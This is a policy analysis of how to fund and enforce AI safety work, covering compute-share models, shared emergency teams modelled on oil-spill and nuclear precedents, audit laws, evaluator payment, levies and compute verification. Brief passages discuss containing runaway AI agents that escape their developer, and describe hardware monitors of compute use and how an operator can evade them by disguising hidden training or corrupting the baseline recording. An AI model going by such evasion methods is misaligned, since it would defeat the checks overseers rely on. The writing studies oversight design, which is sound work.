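Early safety research works better because it reduces all the later risks. Customers also give up less for it, since the laboratory's models and computing capacity are still relatively limited. These are reasons to be cautious about AI Futures Project's plan to begin with a low minimum and raise it gradually. The plan is compatible with early research if regulators finish their trial period before the dangerous period begins.

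Gan's model also gives a rough idea of how much AI Futures Project's full plan would slow a developer down. If capability research gets a constant share x of the compute, it finishes after t months, where

2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ √(x ÷ 50%)

Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the end by about four months. Cutting it to 5%, as in the group's main example, delays the end by about 15 months, which exceeds Gan's 12-month limit. If the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as AI Futures Project assumes, the delay would be about 10 months.

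The 63.5% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of the amount of service. If value rose more slowly, with the fourth root, the threshold would be above 100%, so capability research should always contribute. If value rose faster, with the three-quarters power, the threshold would fall to 43%.

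Whether capability research should give up compute also depends on its starting share. If it starts with more than 64% of the total, taking some away delays it so little that it should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's 73% figure is above that threshold, but it includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true share for research could be below 64%. A regulator willing to let customers lose more than about 30% of their service should also take some compute from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

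Gan also tested what happens if a regulator must set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases, safety research did not advance capabilities, and setting the shares in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety research did advance capabilities, setting them in advance raised the chance by as much as 5.9 points, because a regulator who had known this could have required much more safety research. Better information about how much safety research helps capabilities could therefore be valuable even if companies never tried to cheat.

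If all of Gan's assumptions were true, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. If it started at 25%, the same kind of plan would reduce it to 14%. The model contains only one regulated laboratory, which has no aims of its own and always follows the rule, and the regulator can see how it uses its compute. The model therefore provides no evidence about whether real developers would comply. If a laboratory raised its reported safety share from 5% to 14.8% only by relabelling other work, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 75%.

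## Access to shared safety capacity as a condition of operating

A company can sometimes meet a spending floor by relabelling work it already does, because the law sets only an amount to spend. An operating condition requires a capability instead. For example, a company may drill an oil well only if it can show that it has access to equipment for capping the well. Sharing that equipment with competitors is usually much cheaper than buying its own, though the law doesn't require sharing.

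Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to have a team on call that can contain a runaway AI agent, and such a team costs $100 million a year however many developers it serves. Five developers sharing one team pay $20 million each. If one of them stops paying, it has to spend $100 million on its own team or stop selling its models. A developer gained by keeping its money in the contribution game, but here it would lose $80 million a year, unless its business is worth so little that it would rather close.

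The founders of a shared safety team could abuse their position by overcharging newcomers. Adding a sixth developer would not raise the team's costs, but the founders could charge that developer almost $100 million, because its own team would cost $100 million. Newcomers therefore depend on fair membership terms or a rival provider.

### Oil spills and runaway wells

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires owners of tankers and many oil facilities to plan for their worst possible spill and to secure the people and equipment to deal with it, by contract or other approved means. From 1993 a tanker without such a plan couldn't carry oil in American waters.

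Few shipowners could have afforded their own fleet to clean up oil spills. The oil industry set up the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation in 1990 and paid for 16 purpose-built ships. Companies get access by joining the Marine Preservation Association, which funds the corporation from members' dues. A company that leaves has to find another responder before it can lawfully carry oil.

Shipowners can switch oil-spill response providers fairly easily, because a for-profit rival to the nonprofit Marine Spill Response Corporation, the National Response Corporation, opened in 1992. It signed up independent contractors instead of building a large fleet. Competition gave shipowners some protection from high dues. But both providers sold compliance with a government rule, so customers had little reason to pay for more than the rule required.

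Unfortunately, the rule measured capacity badly. The Coast Guard credits a skimmer, a machine that collects floating oil, with

daily capacity = hourly pumping rate × 24 × 20%

The 20% allows for darkness, bad weather and other problems. A skimmer that pumps 1,000 barrels an hour counts as 4,800 barrels a day, whether or not it can reach that much thick oil to collect.

In its spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, BP claimed it could recover about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. In April 2010 its Macondo well blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 workers. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped. Over the whole response, skimmers collected about 3% of that, or roughly 150,000 barrels, which is less than a third of what BP had claimed it could recover in a single day. Five large oil companies had nearly identical plans, four of which discussed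 protecting walruses, even though walruses don't live in the Gulf.

BP also had no equipment ready to cap a well a mile under the sea, and the oil flowed for 87 days. In July 2010, while the government had suspended deepwater drilling, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell committed $1 billion to what became the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company. BP joined later and contributed equipment from the Macondo response. In November the Interior Department told operators that, before approving their deepwater wells, it would check whether they had access to adequate containment equipment.

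The founders let other Gulf operators become members, and a non-member could pay for access on a single well. Many smaller operators chose a rival system, which the contractor Helix had put together partly from ships that worked on the Macondo spill. In February 2011 one of these operators, Noble Energy, received the first permit for this kind of well since the disaster. The four founders therefore couldn't have kept smaller competitors out of the Gulf by refusing them access to their system.

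Regulators can test containment equipment more directly than they can test a clean-up plan. In 2012 they had the Marine Well Containment Company lower its capping stack, an assembly of valves that fits over a leaking well, to the seabed under nearly 7,000 feet of water. They ran a similar drill with the Helix group the next year. In 2016 the Interior Department wrote the access requirement into its permanent regulations. Neither group appears to have capped a real deepwater blowout, so the drills are still the best evidence that the equipment works.

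The Macondo blowout cost BP more than $60 billion, so a company that drills in deep water has a strong interest in a good capping stack, even if a bad one would satisfy the regulator. A company that hires an inspector may instead prefer a lenient one, since a strict inspector causes it trouble.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

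INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks there, watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

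No law requires a utility to belong to INPO, but a utility that left would have trouble keeping the insurance it needs to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and charges more for plants with poor grades.

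The utilities also pay for one another's accidents. If the damage to the public exceeds a plant's own liability insurance, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owner of every other reactor to contribute. The maximum contribution is now well over $100 million per reactor.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that INPO worked because utility executives believed another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry, so they cared how other utilities ran their plants. Many of INPO's early leaders came from the nuclear navy and brought its strict habits with them. As at EPRI, local monopolies also made it easier for utilities to share what they learned.

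INPO also needed the regulator. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant for years, but its owner hadn't fixed the problems. Peer pressure was evidently much more persuasive after the shutdown, when INPO sent the company a damning assessment and the company's top executives soon left.

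American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, along with tougher regulation and competitive electricity markets that rewarded owners for keeping plants running. But its inspections have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught the damage in time.

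The chemical industry tried something similar without the inspections. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade the association neither required outside audits nor expelled members for breaking the codes.

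King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members across about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after the programme began members improved more slowly than non-members. Membership may have let poor performers look respectable with little effort. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

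Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that members' plants had fewer accidents. The two findings are compatible because an explosion hurts the company that owns the plant and embarrasses the rest of the industry, while routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbours. An AI industry body might likewise handle the risks that worry its members fairly well and neglect the others.

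### What AI laws and bills require

American lawmakers have started to require outside evaluation of frontier developers, though not yet shared facilities.

| Law or proposal | What is mandatory | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | A yearly audit, from January 2028 | The developer | The developer, but not by result |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted | No evaluation | A developer that wants one | The company assessed, but not by result |
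| FRONTIER Act, large developers | A yearly audit | The developer | The developer, but not by result |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | Not specified |
| Anthropic's June framework | Regular review by an independent evaluator | The developer, with random assignment as an option | Left open, with pooled or government money as options |
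| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation by a registered evaluator | Apparently the developer | The developer may, but not by result |
| Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act | Access for the National Security Agency before release | The law names the agency | Presumably taxpayers |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | Undecided | Probably the body | Probably its members |

Illinois passed the first American law requiring large AI developers to undergo outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so mandatory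 audits have bipartisan support there.

The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and the maximum is $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported. That is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. A developer that complies with equivalent federal rules may not need a separate state audit, because officials must list federal requirements at least as strict as the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

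California took the opposite approach in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. But SB 813 says explicitly that it doesn't require anyone to hire an approved organisation as a condition of operating (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

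Developers might still want an audit for protection in court. The first version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to pay for one, but it is safer for the public because a lenient audit offers less protection against a lawsuit. More broadly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

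The Massachusetts senate has considered requiring developers to hire evaluators to look for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under one of its two levels of evaluation, "large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass this audit easily.

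"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. That organisation would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft before the government saw it. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

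A very large developer that refused to hire a verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. The bill automatically bans a large developer from operating only if it hasn't registered or paid a registration fee, and that fee covers just the cost of running the register.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier also wouldn't begin until a year after the department licensed the first organisation with room for a client, so developers would have little reason to help a verifier get started. The oil rules, by contrast, set a deadline or withheld permits, and companies built what they needed. When the Act's one-year delay ended, every very large developer would have to have hired a licensed verifier, even if that first organisation could handle only one client.

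The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage, although Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims. Anthropic also warned that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

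Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, without licences or government standards. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". Hashim also noted that this draft and the FRONTIER Act would each override the Illinois law. If either passed before 2028, the first compulsory state audits might never happen.

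CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), but that promise doesn't cover licensing.

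Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the proposed FINRA-style body with the industry, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). FINRA membership is a condition of operating because federal law requires it of almost every American firm that trades securities for the public, and a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. FINRA's own staff, paid from members' fees, examine the firms. If no law required developers to join the AI body, it would still have the fees and the staff, but a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

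### Who should pay the evaluator

An evaluator can get its money from the developer it examines, from a pool that many developers pay into, or from the government.

Payment by the developer is the easiest to arrange and the worst for independence. A ban on fees tied to the result doesn't stop a developer from replacing an evaluator it dislikes. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from one client and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose the client, honesty costs it

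0.2 × 5 × $5 million = $5 million

or a full year's fee. The FRONTIER Act puts some weight on the other side. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would discourage lenient reports, but it might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves.

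Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Their more hopeful example is from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 businessmen to found a joint inspection association. It grew into TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices.

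The best evidence for pooled payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced spot checks on their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so pooled payment alone might have achieved less. It is also easier to check a pollution reading by repeating it than to check an assessment of an AI model's danger.

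A government evaluator is financially independent of developers but depends on politicians. CNA reported that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A developer in such a dispute could reasonably doubt that a government team would judge its models on their merits. An administration could also tell its evaluators to be lenient with a company it favoured.

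Developers can add capacity faster than a government agency because they can sign contracts immediately and pay higher salaries. But each developer would build only as much as it needed for its own examination. A pool could pay for staff, secure facilities and new tests that several evaluators use. If every assessment took six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, eight developers would keep 48 specialists busy all year. Few organisations could recruit that many without a promise of steady work.

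The government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. Warner's bill would use that knowledge by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency their models at least 21 days before release, and would fine those that refuse at least $100,000 a day. But a model could go on sale after 21 days even if the agency hadn't finished testing it, King & Spalding noted, and the developer wouldn't have to fix what the agency found.

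An evaluator with two paying clients loses half its income if one leaves. Rotating evaluators between developers protects their independence but makes this problem worse, because each move ends a contract. An evaluator paid from a shared pool keeps its income when it changes developers. Government funding can change with each yearly budget.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest contributions of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. If all of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 counted, those four alone would owe about $363 million in total, more than enough to pay for a few dozen evaluators. But a developer that rents computing power has much less capital spending than one that owns data centres, so charging by capital spending could undercharge OpenAI and Anthropic.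 Contributions would also fall sharply if the building boom ended, while the models would still need testing.

The bigger problem is that they would begin with voluntary contributions, through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. They cite that fund's outside manager as a precedent for independent administration, but the forum now runs the fund itself. A compulsory pool would be more reliable. A law could bar a developer from releasing a model until it had paid its share and accepted the evaluator the pool assigned. Public money could then cover the classified work and keep some capacity under government control.

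### How AI differs from oil and nuclear power

INPO began with dozens of utilities, while only a handful of companies would contribute to an AI pool. A small group can agree on terms quickly, but each member has a lot of power. If one of the five developers in the earlier example left the market, each of the others would have to pay $25 million instead of $20 million. A developer that pays a fifth of the evaluators' budget may also expect them to listen when it complains about their work. The pool would therefore need reserves, as well as a board that developers don't control.

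AI companies also have more to hide from one another than utilities do. INPO can send a manager from one utility to inspect another because they don't compete for the same customers, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic might learn enough to save OpenAI months of research. California's law avoids this by bringing engineers from competing companies into working groups on evaluation standards, where they can discuss methods without opening their models to each other. The examiners have to be outsiders, and many of them may hope to work for a developer one day. Anthropic's framework suggests waiting periods before evaluators take such jobs.

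Competition also weakens the sense of shared fate. A serious accident could bring strict regulation for every developer, but a smaller one might only send the company's customers to its rivals. AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer or its shared liability. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers with credible evaluations, though they concede that the potential losses are global and hard to insure.

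The lack of an agreed standard is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An engineer can say how much oil a well might release and whether a capping stack can hold the pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would instead have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. An evaluator who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 expects losses of $100 million a year and approves the model. One who puts it at 1 in 100 expects losses of $10 billion and rejects it. Both could be competent and honest, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator will hire the first.

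Emergency response has fewer of these problems. A developer whose own agents escape has good reason to want a team that can stop them, especially if it has to pay for the damage. The team would need to know how to cut off an agent's computing power, credentials and network access, which usually doesn't require trade secrets about the model. Regulators could test the team with unannounced drills, as oil regulators did with the capping stacks. None of the AI laws and bills in the table requires developers to have access to such a team. Lawmakers who want to copy the oil industry's approach should start with this requirement, and they should base it on what the team can do in a drill so that a boilerplate plan isn't enough to comply.

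## Measuring, collecting and enforcing contributions

A levy, a spending floor or a shared pool for evaluators can work only if someone calculates what each developer owes. The developer knows its own sales, research and machines far better than an official does, and it saves money by underreporting them. If it contributes computing time, it also has an incentive to overvalue each hour.

### Revenue, research spending and compute

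| Contribution base | How officials can check it | How a company can shrink it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts, tax returns and customers' invoices | Bundling AI with other products, or counting sales only after resellers take their cut | Last year's figure is far too low for a fast-growing company |
| Research spending | Audited accounts for the total, but the company's own records for the split | Relabelling research as customer service or product work | Fixed dollar thresholds soon cover more companies |
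| Compute | Suppliers' bills and electricity meters, otherwise the company's own reports | Training abroad, or in several smaller runs | Chips and training methods improve within months |

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because auditors, tax authorities and investors already look at it. It is also much steadier than profit. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million but a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Most of the difference came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss.

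The main problem with basing a levy on revenue is delay. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's sales grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its sales in 2025 were $4.6 billion, so a 0.1% levy on the previous year's revenue would charge it $4.6 million in 2026. The same rate applied to its sales in those nine months of 2026 would have raised $33 million. A government could avoid the delay by collecting estimated payments every quarter and settling the difference after the year ends, as the United States does with corporate income tax.

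The law also has to specify whose revenue counts when one company resells another's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and Anthropic records their cut as a sales and marketing cost. If Anthropic counted only what it kept after paying them, its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of the year would be up to $3.1 billion lower. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they could charge it less for computing and take a larger cut of its sales instead, which would reduce a levy based on what it keeps. A levy on sales before the resellers' cut would prevent this, but the resellers should not have to pay again on the same sales.

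A levy on research spending would depend on how each company divides its costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. All of this work runs on the same machines, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

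If Anthropic reclassified 10% of its total compute bill from research to serving customers, its reported research compute spending would fall by about 15% with no change in how it used its machines. This would be less attractive because investors would see the share of revenue left after serving customers drop from 85% to 80%. A company about to sell shares may well care more about that figure than about a small levy.

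Compute is the hardest basis for contributions to check, and it goes out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that companies reported themselves. Developers could also stay under a compute limit by splitting up their training or using a large model's answers to train a smaller one.

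In February 2025, no known model had used more than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). New York has since adopted that figure as a threshold. Ansari estimates that the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown about thirteenfold between February 2025 and December 2026, and the threshold would cover many models well behind the best. A fixed charge per operation would have a different problem, because each leading developer's bill for its largest run would quadruple every year.

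*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, partly because a fixed model threshold would eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. For a levy, the best compromise is probably a charge on revenue, with a minimum payment based on research spending for laboratories with few sales. Officials could use compute records to help spot companies whose reported figures look too low.

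### Separating AI revenue at Microsoft

A company that sells only AI has little room to argue about which of its revenue comes from AI, but Microsoft has a great deal. In January 2025 it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Microsoft 365 Personal subscription and raised the American price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. It could count the AI part of that subscription in at least four ways:

| Method | AI revenue per subscriber per month | Yearly levy at 0.1%, for every 10 million subscribers |
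|---|---|---|
| Copilot is a free extra | $0 | $0 |
| The price increase is for Copilot | $3.00 | $360,000 |
| Split the price in proportion to separate prices | $7.40 | $888,000 |
| Count the whole subscription | $9.99 | $1.2 million |

The third method is the usual one in American accounting for products sold as a bundle. Microsoft was then selling a separate Copilot subscription for $20 a month. That is 74% of the $26.99 the two products cost when bought separately, so 74% of the $9.99 bundle price counts as AI revenue. This share is probably too high, since the $20 version let customers use Copilot much more.

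Microsoft could also move revenue between its own divisions. If its software division pays its cloud division to run Copilot, managers can set the price as they like. A levy should therefore count only sales to outside customers and prescribe one method for dividing a bundle's revenue among its products.

Officials can also compare what companies report to the levy authority with what they tell investors. In the same month as the price rise, Microsoft said its AI business had passed $13 billion a year in revenue. A company that reports much higher AI sales to shareholders than to the levy authority should have to explain the difference.

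### The value of donated computing time

Suppose a developer owes a shared facility $20 million and offers 5 million processor-hours instead. Assume the list price is $6 an hour, but customers who sign a one-year contract pay $3. Each processor and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Valuation | Value of the donation | Against the $20 million owed |
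|---|---|---|
| List price | $30 million | $10 million over |
| Contract price | $15 million | $5 million short |
| Contract price, counting only the 60% of hours that researchers use | $9 million | $11 million short |
| Electricity on machines that would otherwise be idle | $0.7 million | $19.3 million short |

The developer would want to value its donated computing hours at the list price. But the facility could buy the same hours from a cloud company under contract for $15 million, so the donation is worth at most that much to the facility, and less if researchers can't use some of the hours.

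Donating model credits costs a company more when its machines are busy. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the £200 million of credits that it and OpenAI promised Britain cost the same share to provide, the companies would spend about £29 million on them. But Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has. If the credits displaced paying customers, the companies could lose up to £200 million in sales.

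Computing prices can also change between the promise and the delivery. In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its servers with Nvidia H100 chips by 44%. A donor that valued its donated server hours at the old price would have reported a contribution 79% larger than at the new price.

A facility could prevent most of these problems by crediting donations at the lowest price the donor charges comparable customers on the day researchers use the machines. It should count only the hours researchers use, and specify the type of chip and how many must be available at once. Capping contributions in kind, perhaps at half of what each developer owes, would leave the facility with cash for salaries. Without a cap, every developer might contribute only computing time, all in the same slack month.

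### What outsiders can verify about compute use

Cloud companies already record how many processors each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. Ansari rates these records as usable by regulators now. They don't cover a developer's own data centres, but electricity meters there give a rough check on total computing use.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a more thorough method called compute accounting. A developer declares the work its machines have done, and a verifier checks whether the declared work adds up to what the machines could have done:

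unexplained time = processors × hours available − hours verified

A data centre with 100,000 processors has 876 million processor-hours a year. If a verifier can account for 97% of them, the remaining 26 million or so are enough to keep 3,000 processors busy all year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that they produce the claimed results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that would issue a receipt for each job and confirm when chips were idle.

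Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, developers could evade most technical checks.

Outsiders can already distinguish some broad types of computing work, at least in a laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 processor to distinguish between training a model, running a finished one and doing work unrelated to AI. Their software was 97% accurate, even for models it hadn't seen before. When they disguised training as ordinary use, the detection rate for one disguise fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

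*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the electric current supplied to an H200 GPU while it did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which he alternated hidden training with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

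A developer could also corrupt the original recording, which sets the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to this half-hour of readings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and still raised no alarm on permitted work. He used a small model on one chip and didn't test an operator who learns how the detector works and adapts to it, so the monitor could perform much worse in a real data centre.

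None of these measurements shows what the work is for. A safety team testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon runs a finished model, just as a customer does.

Enforcing a minimum share for safety therefore has to rely on project records, published results and people who know what the teams were doing. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but these methods work only if enough of those involved are willing to talk. Relabelling a large research programme as safety work would involve many employees, which makes a leak more likely. Some cheating would still go unnoticed, so fines need to be well above the amount a company saves by cheating.

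### Legal limits

American law often treats taxes and fees differently. Broadly, a fee pays for a service to the payer or for the cost of regulating the payer, while a tax raises money for the public. In California, a tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. A regulatory fee needs only a simple majority, but it can't exceed the reasonable cost of the regulation. A charge for reviewing developers' safety plans would probably be a fee, and one that funded a public supercomputer would probably be a tax.

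Whether a charge is a tax or a fee matters less when Congress lets a federal agency set the rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of the telephone Universal Service Fund argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its charges were taxes, so Congress had to set a rate or a maximum. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. It said the distinction does not affect how far Congress can delegate, and that Congress had limited the agency enough by telling it to collect "sufficient" money for defined purposes.

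Congress could therefore let an agency adjust an AI levy every year, as long as the law specified who must pay and what the money was for. But the Court's decision relied on the private company running the telephone fund giving only non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. A levy rate set by an industry body itself would be much harder to defend in court. Castle's *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework* adds that Justice Kavanaugh supported the decision partly because he considered the FCC an executive agency. Letting an agency independent of the president adjust the levy could invite another legal challenge.

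The First Amendment also limits the speech a compulsory fund can pay for. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001) the Supreme Court struck down a charge on mushroom companies that mainly paid for general mushroom advertising. United Foods wanted to tell customers that its mushrooms were better, and the Court held that the government couldn't make it pay for a message it disagreed with. But in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) the Court allowed a charge of $1 a head on cattle to pay for beef advertisements, because the government controlled the message.

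These cases pose little legal risk to an AI fund that buys tests and pays engineers, especially if the fund is part of a wider system of regulation. The risk would be greater if the fund paid for a public campaign about the dangers of AI. Government control of the message would make the campaign easier to defend in court, but an independent evaluator shouldn't need officials' permission to publish its findings. It would be safer to use the levy for testing and leave campaigns to donors.

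Antitrust law gives joint research some protection. Under a 1984 law that Congress later extended to joint production and standard-setting, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can usually recover only actual losses, not triple that amount. Developers could therefore share the cost of safety tests at fairly low legal risk, but an agreement to add the same surcharge to their customers' bills would look like price-fixing.

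In the EU, money from a compulsory levy counts as state money if the government controls it. A fund that gave selected companies free computing time or cheap tests could be giving them state aid, which usually needs the European Commission's approval unless it is small or falls under a standard exemption. Buying services from companies at market prices is much less likely to count as state aid. Governments can also charge larger companies a higher rate. In 2021 the EU's highest court found that Poland's graduated tax on retailers and Hungary's on advertising weren't state aid.

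### Trade retaliation and leaving a market

Canada has tried several ways to make large technology companies pay, and the American government has been a bigger obstacle than the companies' threats to leave. Canada's digital services tax would have taken 3% of the biggest firms' revenue from Canadian users. Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped it in 2025, just before the first payment was due, to restart trade talks with the United States, according to *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments* (Karadeglija, 2026).

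In 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator told streaming services with at least C$25 million in yearly Canadian revenue to pay 5% of it into funds for Canadian programmes, according to Cassels' *Hitting Rewind For Streaming Services*. The companies challenged the rule in court. In May 2026 the regulator raised the contribution for large services to 15%. Less than two weeks later the government told it to back down and promised C$600 million of public money instead. Karadeglija's *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers’ financial contributions* (2026) reported that the American ambassador and the streamers' trade association had objected to the higher rate.

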